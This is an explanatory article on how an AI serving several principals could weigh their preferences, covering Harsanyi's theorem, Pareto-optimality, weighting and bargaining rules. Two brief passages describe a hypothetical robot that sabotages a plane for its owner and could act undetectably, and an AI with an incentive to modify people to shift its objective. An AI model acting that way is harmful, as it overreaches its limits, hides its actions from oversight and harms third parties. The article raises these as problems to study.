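# How one AI could weigh the preferences of many people: Harsanyi's weighted sum, weights set by predictive accuracy, and the utility monster

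## What does it mean for one AI to act for many people?

An AI system acts for many people when several people or institutions have a claim on what it does and do not all want the same thing. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the examples of a couple who give their domestic robot conflicting orders and two states, allies or adversaries, that jointly deploy one very powerful AI system. In both cases the machine's behaviour will be some compromise, even if nobody wrote one down beforehand. Economists and moral philosophers have long studied how to combine different people's wishes into a single ranking, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have taken up the question for machines.

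Critch worked on this problem partly for political reasons. If two states cannot agree on what a joint system should do, each may build its own, and the resulting race leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) adds milder cases, such as office software that a team controls jointly or a security system that several companies share. The parties can always fall back on separate systems, so a shared one has to be attractive to each party.

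### One machine and many humans

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote that paper, presented the problem to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). His general proposal for AI is that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. He summarizes these principles in a slide talk from the same year, *Provably Beneficial AI*, and lists the weighing of preferences as a separate problem on a slide headed "One robot, many humans".

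Russell thinks the hard part of acting for many people is conflict between them, which can arise even when they all want the same thing. If everyone wants to be the all-powerful ruler of the universe, nearly everyone will be disappointed. He considers differences between people easier to handle. A robot can serve a vegetarian household by predicting what its members want to eat, without becoming a vegetarian itself, and it can cook meat for the neighbours when they borrow it for a weekend. He made a similar point to the magazine Noema, which reports in *Human-Compatible AI* that he knows of nobody in alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want) who expects to install one universal set of human values.

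Russell objects to having each machine serve its owner and ignore everybody else. In his example, a robot named Robbie belongs to Harriet, who has booked a meeting with the secretary-general for the evening of her wedding anniversary. Robbie solves the problem by arranging a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell argues that making Harriet legally liable for such acts would not help much, because a loyal robot would then have a reason to act undetectably. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of the book on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies that once most people own such robots, the other robots will watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it, much as people now restrain one another's human servants. Hanson may be right about Harriet, but his reply does not address the couple or the two states. Each pair shares one machine,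 and loyalty to the owner does not settle what a machine should do when it has two owners.

The machine also cannot serve everyone alive equally. Russell imagines Harriet coming home hungry to a perfectly impartial robot, Robbie, who tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell concludes that it must keep some loyalty to its owner. Somebody therefore has to decide whose preferences count before applying any theory of how to combine them.

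Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that a powerful system that starts out serving one party will soon attract other claimants. Outsiders will want some control over anything with so much potential impact, and its creators may disagree about how to use it once they see what it can do. The argument rests on familiar incentives rather than measurements.

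### Principals, policies and lotteries

A *principal* is a person or group, such as Harriet or a state, on whose behalf the AI acts. Critch and Russell work mostly with two principals, Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to divide a cake. The robot can give Alice the whole cake, give each of them half, or give Bob the whole cake.

A *policy* is a rule for what the AI does after every possible history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, so a policy can be very large. If the robot sees whether the cake is red or green before it cuts, even this toy problem has nine policies, because the robot can take any of three actions for each color. That count excludes policies that involve chance, such as tossing a coin for the cake. Alice and Bob choose the policy before the robot starts, and both know what it is.

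What happens depends on the world as well as the policy, so a policy gives each principal a *lottery*, which is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. An outcome here means a whole course of events, so a principal may care about the order of events as well as how they end.

To compare lotteries, give each outcome a number, its *utility*, then multiply each utility by the probability of its outcome and add up the products. The total is the *expected utility* of the policy. For a principal *j* and a policy π it is

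EU_j(π) = Σ P(x | π) · u_j(x),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x, P(x | π) is the probability of x if the AI follows π, and u_j is the principal's utility function. Critch and Russell give Alice a utility of 0 for no cake, 20 for half a cake and 30 for a whole one, and Bob values his own share in the same way. Tossing a fair coin for the whole cake is then worth ½ · 30 + ½ · 0 = 15 to each of them. An even split is worth 20.

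### What a utility function records

It is not obvious why anyone should rank lotteries by an average, or where a number like 20 comes from. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered both questions with one theorem. They proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, there is a utility function such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give the conditions in a form close to this:

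- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the person finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence.* If A is better than B, it stays better when the same chance of some third lottery C is mixed into both.
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

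The numbers come from how people compare gambles. Alice's best outcome is the whole cake and her worst is none. Suppose she finds a two in three chance of the whole cake, and otherwise none, exactly as good as half a cake for certain. Then half a cake belongs two thirds of the way up her scale, which is 20 on the example's scale from 0 to 30.

We can show that the value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities, by replacing outcomes with equivalent lotteries. Suppose Alice faces an even chance of half a cake or a whole one. She can replace the half cake with its equivalent, a two-in-three chance of the whole. Her chance of the whole cake is then ½ · ⅔ + ½ · 1 = 5⁄6, which is worth 25 on the scale. This is the average of 20 for the half cake and 30 for the whole. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk build up the general case the same way, by swapping equivalent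 lotteries and simplifying the probabilities.

The theorem does not show that real people meet the four conditions. A utility function here describes how someone chooses among risks, not how much happiness they get. Adding any constant to all of a person's utilities moves the zero, and multiplying them all by any positive number changes the unit, but the new numbers represent the same preferences. Here are three lotteries for Alice, first on the original scale and then with every utility multiplied by ten.

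| Lottery for Alice | Expected utility (0, 20, 30) | Expected utility (0, 200, 300) | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of the whole cake, otherwise none | 24 | 240 | 1st |
| Half the cake for certain | 20 | 200 | 2nd |
| 50% chance of the whole cake, otherwise none | 15 | 150 | 3rd |

The ranking doesn't change, and she still values a two-in-three chance of the whole cake exactly as much as half a cake. Russell makes the same observation with pinpricks and lollipops. If one Alice values a pinprick at −1 and a lollipop at +1, and another values them at −1000 and +1000, both will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, and nobody could tell the two apart from their choices.

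Bob's scale is as arbitrary as Alice's, and the theorem doesn't relate the two, so her 30 and his 30 need not represent the same amount of anything.

### Pareto-optimality and the reachable pairs

Some comparisons between policies need no common scale. If one policy is better for Alice and no worse for Bob, the robot has no reason, as far as these two are concerned, to follow the other. Economists call a policy *Pareto-optimal* when no available alternative improves on it in this way. The term has two versions:

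- A policy is *strongly* Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for at least one principal and worse for none.
- A policy is *weakly* Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for every principal.

Critch and Russell define "Pareto-optimal" in the strong sense. Critch, writing alone, used the weak sense, as did Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. Below, "Pareto-optimal" means strongly Pareto-optimal unless qualified.

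Each policy can be plotted as a point on a chart with Alice's expected utility along the bottom and Bob's up the side. Giving Alice the whole cake is the point (30, 0), splitting it evenly is (20, 20), and giving Bob the whole cake is (0, 30). The robot can also choose randomly between two policies once, at the start, and then stick to the result. An even chance of giving Alice the whole cake or splitting it gives (25, 10), halfway along the straight line between those two policies' points. By varying the odds, the robot can reach any point on that line.

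The same goes for any two policies, so the set of reachable pairs has no holes or dents. For the cake, it is a solid triangle with corners at (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30). In the problems that Critch and Russell treat, where the machine has finitely many possible actions and observations and a fixed number of steps, the set always has flat sides and a finite number of corners. It has one dimension for each principal, so with three principals it is a solid body.

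The Pareto-optimal policies lie on the upper-right edge of the figure. In the cake example, this edge runs from (0, 30) to (20, 20) and then to (30, 0). Moving along it makes one principal better off at the other's expense, at a rate that changes at (20, 20). Alice gains 20 and Bob loses 10 between (0, 30) and (20, 20), but she gains only 10 and he loses 20 between (20, 20) and (30, 0). The coin toss for the whole cake, at (15, 15), is on the triangle's third side, and the even split, at (20, 20), is better for both.

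The two versions of Pareto-optimality differ where the figure has a vertical or horizontal side. Suppose that when the robot gives Alice the whole cake, it can also give Bob a biscuit that is worth 5 to him and nothing to her. That adds the point (30, 5), directly above (30, 0). Giving Alice the cake and Bob nothing is still weakly Pareto-optimal, because no policy gives Alice more than 30 and so none can make them both better off. It is no longer strongly Pareto-optimal, because Bob could have had the biscuit without making Alice worse off. This distinction matters whenever the AI's objective may give no weight to a principal's interests.

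### Form, weights and acceptability

Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. In the original triangle, giving the whole cake to either Alice or Bob is Pareto-optimal. Any AI that serves several people raises three further questions, which need different kinds of argument.

One question is what form the AI's objective should take. The AI needs a single quantity to maximise, and an obvious candidate is a weighted sum, which multiplies each principal's utility by a fixed number, the *weight*, and adds the results. The economist John Harsanyi proved that under certain conditions the objective must be a weighted sum. His proof is mathematical, so one can check it without holding any view about what Alice and Bob deserve.

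The proof does not determine what the weights should be. An instruction to weigh people equally is incomplete while the scales of their utilities are arbitrary. With the current numbers, the three divisions of the cake have sums of 30, 40 and 30, so a robot with equal weights will split it. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten changes none of his preferences, but the sums become 30, 220 and 300, and the same robot now gives Bob the whole cake.

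Someone may accept the weighted sum and agree to the weights, yet still reject the resulting policy. The best-known reason for rejecting it is the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, an imagined being who gains more from any resource than others lose by giving it up. People outside the arrangement may also have reasons to reject it. Two states could agree on a policy that suits them both and ruins a third, and it would still be Pareto-optimal for those two states.

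All of this assumes that the AI knows what its principals want. In practice it has to find out, and they may not be candid. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a game in which several humans first show their preferences by choosing among options, and a robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Each human may gain by misleading the robot, but has to choose a worse option to do so, and the paper examines how far that loss keeps people honest.

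Until the section on factual disagreement, we also assume that the principals share a *prior*, meaning that they assign the same probabilities before the AI has observed anything. Alice and Bob then agree on how likely each outcome is under each policy. If both think the cake is equally likely to be red or green, giving it to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green is equivalent to tossing a coin for it. That policy is worth 15 to each, and both would rather split the cake. If they disagreed about the colour, they might not both prefer to split it.

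## Must a Pareto-optimal policy maximise a weighted sum?

Two easily confused theorems link Pareto-optimality to weighted sums. The first concerns a single policy. If the AI can choose between policies by lottery and the principals share a prior, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. The second, Harsanyi's, concerns a ranking of all possible lotteries. If the AI ranks lotteries by the expected value of its own utility function and follows its principals wherever they agree, that function must be a weighted sum of theirs. An AI could choose a Pareto-optimal policy every time without having such a ranking, in which case Harsanyi's theorem would not apply to it.

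### The supporting line

The theorem about single policies follows from the shape of the reachable set. Suppose a policy gives Alice an expected utility of a and Bob an expected utility of b, and no other policy is better for both. We want a straight line that touches the reachable set at (a, b), with the whole set on one side of it.

1. Let Q be the region of the chart to the right of (a, b) and above it, where both principals do better. No reachable point lies in Q, because the policy behind it would be better for both.
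2. The reachable set and Q are both convex, which means that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. By a standard theorem of geometry, some straight line separates any two convex sets that do not overlap. Write this line as w_A · x + w_B · y = c, where the sum is at least c throughout Q and at most c throughout the reachable set.
3. Neither weight is negative. Q contains points as far to the right as we like, and with a negative w_A the sum at those points would drop below c. The same goes for Bob's weight and points high up.
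4. Points in Q come as close as we like to (a, b), so the sum at (a, b) is at least c. But (a, b) is reachable, so the sum there is also at most c. It therefore equals c, and no reachable point has a higher sum.

The policy at (a, b) therefore maximises the weighted sum with weights w_A and w_B. With three principals the line becomes a plane, and the same argument applies.

In the cake example, let Alice's weight be w and Bob's 1 − w. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30w, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − w), and the even split always scores 20. The even split therefore has the highest score when w is between one third and two thirds. At exactly two thirds, the even split, giving Alice everything, and every lottery between the two all score 20. Every policy along a side of the figure may therefore maximise the same weighted sum, in which case the weights alone don't determine which one to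 choose.

### Why the lotteries matter

Without lotteries, the reachable set may not be convex, and the theorem can fail. Suppose the AI has only three options. Alice's favourite gives her 10 and Bob 0, Bob's favourite gives her 0 and him 10, and a compromise gives each of them 4.5. The compromise is Pareto-optimal, because switching to either favourite would make one person worse off. But no weighted sum selects it, because with weights w and 1 − w, at least one favourite always scores 5 or more, while the compromise scores 4.5.

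A coin toss between the two favourites gives each person an expected 5, so the compromise is no longer Pareto-optimal once the AI may toss a coin. A compromise worth (6, 6) would still be Pareto-optimal. It has the highest score when 10w and 10(1 − w) are both below 6, which is when w is between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Option | Utilities (Alice, Bob) | Score at w = 0.3 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
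| Alice's favourite | (10, 0) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Bob's favourite | (0, 10) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Compromise | (4.5, 4.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Coin toss between the favourites | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Better compromise | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At each limit, the better compromise, (6, 6), ties with one of the favourites. Beyond that limit the AI chooses the favourite, although (6, 6) is still Pareto-optimal. Anyone who wants (6, 6) therefore has to choose the weights carefully.

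### Zero weights

The converse is easier to prove. If every weight is positive, a policy that maximises the weighted sum is strongly Pareto-optimal, because a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the sum.

A policy that maximises a weighted sum may not be strongly Pareto-optimal if a weight is zero. Suppose one policy is worth (10, 0) to Alice and Bob and another is worth (10, 5), and Alice has a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 0. Both policies score 10, so the AI may choose (10, 0), which is only weakly Pareto-optimal because (10, 5) is better for Bob and no worse for Alice. With non-negative weights that are not all zero, "Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum" is therefore true only of weak Pareto-optimality. An AI whose objective gives somebody a weight of zero needs a further instruction to help that person when doing so makes nobody else worse off.

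Pairing strong Pareto-optimality with strictly positive weights repairs the statement in the problems that Critch and Russell treat, because the reachable set has flat sides and finitely many corners. Even the policy that gives Alice the whole cake maximises a sum with a positive weight for Bob, since any weight for Alice above two thirds selects that policy.

On a curved edge, a strongly Pareto-optimal policy may not maximise any weighted sum with strictly positive weights. Suppose Alice and Bob can reach every pair of non-negative utilities with x² + y² ≤ 100. The point (10, 0) is strongly Pareto-optimal, because nothing else gives Alice as much as 10. But giving Bob 1 lowers Alice's utility by about 0.05, and giving him 0.1 lowers it by about 0.0005. Bob's gain per unit of Alice's loss grows without limit as the steps get smaller, so any positive weight for Bob, however small, moves the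 AI away from (10, 0). Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, relates this to an older distinction in the theory of optimisation. A strongly Pareto-optimal point is "proper" if no one's gain from leaving it can exceed some fixed multiple of the others' losses, and points that lack this property cannot come from strictly positive weights.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The supporting line gives weights for one policy in one problem. In another problem, the same AI might choose a policy whose weights are quite different. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, makes a stronger assumption and gets a single set of weights for every choice. He assumes that society's preferences over lotteries, here the AI's, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. By their theorem, the AI then has its own utility function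 W. Harsanyi asks how W relates to the individuals' utility functions.

To begin the proof, suppose there are two lotteries, and Alice's expected utility is the same under both, and so is Bob's. Both people are then indifferent between the lotteries, so an AI that respects unanimity must be indifferent too. W therefore depends only on Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, and we can write it as a function f of the pair.

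Mixing lotteries shows that f is linear. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain this step by comparing two coin tosses, which we can put into numbers. Suppose the AI's utility is 0 if Alice and Bob both get nothing, 6 for (10, 0) and 4 for (0, 10). These values are free choices. The value of (10, 10) is not, as the following comparison shows:

- In a joint toss, heads gives both people 10 and tails gives both of them nothing. The AI's expected utility is half of f(10, 10).
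- In a separate toss, heads gives Alice 10 and Bob nothing, and tails does the reverse. The AI's expected utility is ½ · 6 + ½ · 4 = 5.

Alice and Bob each expect 5 from either toss, so the AI must value the two tosses equally. This makes f(10, 10) equal to 10, the sum of 6 and 4. The same reasoning gives the value of f for every other pair. For example, a 60 per cent chance of (10, 10), and otherwise nothing for anyone, is worth 6 to each person and 6 to the AI, so f(6, 6) is 6. In general, f(x, y) = 0.6x + 0.4y, where the weights are the AI's values for (10, 0) and (0, 10) divided by ten.

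For any two pairs of utilities u and v, and any probability λ, the argument is that

f(λu + (1 − λ)v) = λf(u) + (1 − λ)f(v).

Both sides are the AI's utility for the mixed lottery. The left side is calculated from the individuals' expected utilities, and the right side from the AI's own expected-utility calculation. A function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect any choice. Someone who cares about equality may object to the comparison of the two tosses, since the separate toss is certain to leave one person with nothing. Amartya Sen's and Peter Diamond's objections start from this point, and they bear on whether the theorem supports utilitarianism.

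*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) reports that Harsanyi's proof contains a mistake, which prompted other economists to supply a variety of proofs. *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives one of the shortest, and lists an AI that serves several humans among the theorem's possible applications. Hänni treats each utility function as a vector with one number for each outcome. If W is not a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions plus a constant, part of it points in a direction at right angles to all of them. Shifting probability a little in that direction raises the AI's expected utility without changing any individual's, which contradicts unanimity.

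For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes: Alice gets a cake, Bob gets it in the kitchen, or Bob gets it in the garden. Alice's utilities are 1, 0 and 0, in that order, and Bob's are 0, 1 and 1. If the AI prefers Bob to eat in the garden, it favours moving a tenth of the probability from the kitchen to the garden, even though both people are indifferent. This preference is the part of W that belongs to neither of them, and the unanimity condition rules it out.

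### The signs of the weights

Indifference and mixing do not guarantee positive weights. Hänni points out that an AI that maximised the negative of the sum of everyone's utilities would also be indifferent whenever everyone else was. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi worked with the indifference condition in 1955 and suggested a stronger one in a footnote. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato summarises later work by the economist John Weymark that establishes which condition gives which weights.

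| What the AI must do | Weights |
|---|---|
| Be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is | Of any sign |
| Rank a lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does | Non-negative |
| Also rank it strictly higher if, in addition, someone strictly prefers it | Positive |

Bob's weight must be positive if some choice matters only to him. In the cake example, the AI might choose between the even split and a lottery that gives Alice the whole cake with probability two thirds and gives it to Bob otherwise. Alice is indifferent, since both are worth 20 to her, but Bob expects 20 from the split and 10 from the lottery. The AI must therefore prefer the split. Its utility is higher for the split by 10 times Bob's weight, so his weight is positive. If such a pair of lotteries exists for each person, the weights are also unique up to a common factor.

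Without such pairs, several sets of weights can describe the same ranking. If Bob's utility is always minus Alice's, a weight of 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob gives the same sum as 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. Hänni derives non-negative weights for the general case by separating two convex sets. The supporting-line proof uses the same method, but applies it to policies instead of utility functions.

Harsanyi's theorem does not require the AI to be able to toss coins. Peitler and Schlag make this point about an arbitrator, who need not be able to randomise but should be able to say how good a random choice would be. Even without a coin, an AI that meets Harsanyi's conditions will never choose the (4.5, 4.5) compromise over both favourites, because it must rank the coin toss above the compromise and at least one of the favourites as high as the toss.

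### Maximin and Nash bargaining

Several well-known rules select Pareto-optimal policies without adding up utilities. *Maximin* chooses the policy that gives the worst-off principal the highest expected utility, so applying it requires comparing Alice's utility level with Bob's. The *Nash bargaining solution* chooses the policy with the largest product of the principals' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree, so applying it requires specifying that outcome.

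Neither rule ever selects a policy when another is better for everyone, so by the supporting-line theorem, every policy they choose maximises some weighted sum. But we find the weights after the rule has chosen, and they change with the available options. Two problems illustrate this. In each, both people get nothing if they fail to agree, and the Pareto-optimal policies lie on a straight line.

| Ends of the line | Maximin chooses | Nash chooses | Weights that make these choices maximal |
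|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) and (0, 20) | (6⅔, 6⅔) | (5, 10) | 2 for Alice, 1 for Bob |
| (20, 0) and (0, 10) | (6⅔, 6⅔) | (10, 5) | 1 for Alice, 2 for Bob |

Alice and Bob each have the same utility function in both problems, and only the available policies differ. An AI that applied the upper row's weights of 2 and 1 to the lower row's problem would give Alice 20 and Bob nothing. Even within one row, the weights do not single out the rule's choice, because every point on the line has the same weighted sum.

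Peitler and Schlag prove that no social preference of the kind Harsanyi assumes could produce the choices of Nash's solution or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives two bargainers the same fraction of the most each could get. Their proof uses a symmetric problem like the one with the two favourites. When only (10, 0), (0, 10) and lotteries between them are available, both rules choose the even coin toss, worth (5, 5), and reject either favourite for certain. An AI that maximises expected utility cannot strictly prefer the toss to both favourites, because it values the toss at the average of their two values, which cannot exceed both. No such preference could produce maximin's choices either, because maximin also ranks the toss strictly above both favourites.

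### Must critics "learn to like it"?

Alex Mennen (2013) uses Harsanyi's theorem in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* to argue that a powerful AI acting on humanity's behalf should add up people's utilities. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) He addresses readers who want such an AI but dislike adding up utilities, usually because of utility monsters. He says they had "better learn to like it", because any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone.

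Mennen replaces Harsanyi's indifference condition with one that is harder to reject, which is that the AI must prefer A to B if everyone does. He also assumes that everyone prefers C to D for at least one pair of options C and D. Harsanyi's condition then follows. If everyone is indifferent between A and B, mixing a small chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B makes everyone prefer the mixture with A, so the AI must prefer it too. As that chance approaches zero, continuity implies that the AI does not prefer B to A. Swapping A and B in this argument shows that it does not prefer A to B either, so it is indifferent between them.

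His warning is correct for an AI that maximises the expected value of something other than a weighted sum. For example, someone concerned about equality might design an AI whose utility is the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities minus the gap between them. This AI values the (4.5, 4.5) compromise at 9 and each favourite at 10 − 10 = 0, so it also values a coin toss between the favourites at 0. It chooses the compromise, though Alice and Bob would both prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 5.

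But maximin, applied to expected utilities, chooses the toss. Neither maximin nor Nash's rule ever selects a policy that everyone would exchange for another available one, so both avoid the unanimous regret that Mennen describes without using a fixed weighted sum. They violate another of his assumptions, that the AI's own preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which he defends by saying that people widely agree any rational agent must satisfy them. Several people who replied to his post questioned the argument at this point. One described six people who want the same indivisible slice of pie. The fair procedure is to roll a die, although each possible result is equally unfair, and an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to prefer the roll. Another wrote that someone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion should ask which premise they reject.

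Rejecting this premise can leave everyone worse off when the AI makes more than one decision. Suppose Alice's and Bob's utilities add up over two days. On Monday the AI can choose (10, 0) or (4, 4), and on Tuesday (0, 10) or (4, 4). If it applies maximin to each day separately, it chooses (4, 4) twice and each person ends up with 8, when both could have had 10. Nash's rule leads to the same loss if both people get 0 on any day they fail to agree. An AI with fixed equal weights gets 10 for each of them without planning ahead. To avoid the loss, a maximin AI has to choose its whole policy at the start and stick to it. It must also keep to the results of its own coin tosses, because if it applied maximin afresh after Alice won a toss, it would toss again.

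If the principals do settle the whole policy in advance, as Critch and Russell assume, much of the disagreement disappears. By the supporting-line theorem, the policy they settle on maximises some weighted sum with fixed weights. Someone who saw only the AI's behaviour could not tell whether its designers had chosen the weights directly or had bargained over the policy. The designers still disagree about where the weights should come from, which Harsanyi's theorem does not specify.

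Another reply asked for a guarantee that the AI would leave nobody worse off than they would be without it. Suppose one principal wants only a universe full of paperclips and another only a universe full of staples, and each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight. An AI that maximises a weighted sum with unequal weights gives everything to one of them and cuts the other's chance from 30 per cent to zero. A coin toss would give each of them a 50 per cent chance, but even with equal weights the AI is indifferent between tossing the coin and picking a winner. A principal who expects to lose would have no reason to agree to such an AI. A different commenter objected that the guarantee would entitle a kidnapper to keep whatever he gains from holding a slave. Whether such a guarantee is reasonable evidently depends on how people got what they would have without the AI.

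Mennen also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. He notes that if the AI's objective followed changes in the population, people and perhaps the AI itself would have an incentive to create, destroy or modify people in order to change the sum.

### Weaker premises

One commenter objected that human beings do not satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. An AI trained on data is also unlikely to respect unanimity in every case. Economists have worked out how much of Harsanyi's theorem remains true when its premises only partly hold. They still assume that everyone assigns the same probabilities, because the theorem generally fails when people's beliefs differ.

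Nascimento weakens unanimity by letting the decision maker go against a unanimous ranking as long as the loss, on the decision maker's own utility scale, is at most some small number ε. He proves that the decision maker's utility function then differs by at most ε/2, at every alternative, from a constant plus some weighted sum of people's utilities with non-negative weights. The converse also holds, and the bound does not grow with the number of people.

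His example of this has the same form as the cake in the kitchen or the garden. Suppose the AI assigns 0 to Alice getting the cake, 0.9 to Bob getting it in the kitchen and 1 to Bob getting it in the garden. Since neither person cares where Bob eats, the AI's preference for the garden violates unanimity by 0.1. Its utility function should therefore lie within 0.05 of a weighted sum. With weights of 0.95 for Bob and 0 for Alice, the sum differs from the AI's utility by exactly 0.05 in both of the outcomes where Bob gets the cake. If the AI assigned 0 to the kitchen, the violation would be 1, the full range of its utilities, and the bound would be trivial, because any function lies within half its own range of a constant.

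Small violations therefore have little effect overall, but an error of 0.05 can still reverse the AI's ranking of two policies that are nearly equal in value. Strictly positive weights are also harder to guarantee when the conditions hold only approximately. Nascimento gives an example in which the decision maker satisfies the approximate form of the strongest condition in Weymark's list, but no weighted sum with a positive weight is close enough.

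Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop the assumption that people can compare any two lotteries. They represent each person by a set of utility functions, and the person finds one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees. They do this because people are sometimes undecided and because, even when people are not, an outsider may have only partial information about their preferences. An AI that is still learning its principals' preferences would be in that outsider's position.

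Society, too, may have a set of utility functions. Danan and colleagues show that if society follows every unanimous ranking, each function in its set is a weighted sum, with non-negative weights, of one function from each person's set. This requires a technical condition, which can always be met if everyone's preferences satisfy a finiteness requirement or if people agree to a minimal extent. Otherwise, some of society's functions may only be limits of such sums. If society only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is, one person can count both for and against the same policy. In one of their examples, a social utility function equals Alice's function plus twice one of Bob's functions minus another of Bob's.

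The theorem allows society to rank options that none of its members can rank. Suppose Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 but are unsure whether half a cake is worth 10 or 20 to them. A coin toss for the whole cake is worth 15 to each, so neither can say whether the toss or an even split is better. An AI that follows the rules of Danan and colleagues may still use 20 for both people and rank the split higher, or use 10 and rank the toss higher.

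Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, close this gap with a second unanimity condition. If nobody finds one lottery at least as good as another, society must not find it so either. In their example, some people prefer policy A to policy B and the rest cannot decide. The usual condition does not apply, because not everyone ranks A above B. But nobody finds B at least as good as A, so under the second condition society must not find it so either.

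They prove that society must then account for every combination of the individuals' utility functions. If there are two outcomes that all the functions rank the same way, each combination has a matching social utility function that is a weighted sum of its members, though the weights may differ between combinations. If all individuals have the same set of utility functions, and society respects both kinds of unanimity, society has that set too, up to changes of scale. With the undecided Alice and Bob, the AI can no longer declare either the toss or the split better.

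An AI with incomplete preferences can rule out some policies, but it will often be left with several that it cannot rank. It still has to act, so its designers must give it a further rule for choosing among them, or a way to ask Alice and Bob before it cuts the cake.

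## Does Harsanyi's theorem make the AI a utilitarian?

Classical utilitarians hold that the best policy produces the greatest total wellbeing, but they gave little reason for adding up people's wellbeing. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds that Jeremy Bentham told readers to sum wellbeing but gave no argument for it, and finds even less in John Stuart Mill. Harsanyi believed his theorem supplied the missing argument. If he was right, an AI that meets his conditions is a utilitarian even if its designers reject utilitarianism.

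### Utility and wellbeing

The utilities in the theorem represent how people choose among gambles. Amartya Sen objected that wellbeing may be a different quantity, which ranks outcomes in the same order but with different gaps between them. A sum of utilities would then not be a sum of wellbeing.

In the previous section, Alice's favourite option had utilities of (10, 0) and the better compromise had (6, 6). Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing.

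| Option | Utilities | Sum of utilities | Wellbeing | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's favourite | (10, 0) | 10 | (100, 0) | 100 |
| Compromise | (6, 6) | 12 | (36, 36) | 72 |

An AI with equal weights chooses the compromise, while a classical utilitarian chooses Alice's favourite. The AI maximises the sum of the square roots of wellbeing, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Philosophers call this view *prioritarianism*, and the theorem allows it. The square root only means that Alice is cautious about risking her own wellbeing. She finds an even chance of 100 or nothing as good as 25 for certain, because both have an expected utility of 5.

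*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) formalizes a related point John Weymark made about notation. When there is no risk, the squares of Alice's utilities rank her options just as her utilities do. If we recorded everyone's preferences using squared utilities, we would have to write the same AI's objective as a sum of square roots. The AI would behave identically, so we can't draw moral conclusions from its objective being a plain sum in one notation.

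In a reply that Greaves quotes, Harsanyi complained that his critic Sen would have people choose policies exactly as utilitarians do while refusing to be called utilitarians. He called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation". In a 1976 article, Sen had already explained that his wellbeing numbers came from introspection and did not have to match anyone's observed behaviour.

Greaves suggests that Harsanyi and Sen may have disagreed about what gives a word its meaning. Perhaps Harsanyi wanted a way to measure wellbeing, which choices under risk provide, whereas Sen was content to take the notion as basic. She thinks neither attitude is tenable. She thinks that before the 1940s the word "wellbeing" did not refer to any particular one of several possible scales, so Harsanyi was free to choose one.

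Even if Greaves is right about the word, a practical question remains for an AI, because in Harsanyi's formula people's attitudes to their own risks also determine how the AI treats inequality between them. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, so a robot that weights them equally splits the cake. Suppose instead that they liked gambling more, and each valued half a cake only as much as a 40 per cent chance of a whole one. Half a cake would then be worth 12 to each of them, so splitting it would score 24, and the robot would give the whole cake, worth 30, to one of them. They may be just as hungry as before, and it seems odd that Alice's taste for gambling should count in favour of giving her half to Bob.

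Harsanyi's defenders can reply that both gamblers would rather toss a coin for the cake, which is worth 15 to each of them, than split it. A robot that split the cake anyway would go against both gamblers' preferences.

### A utilitarian who respects caution

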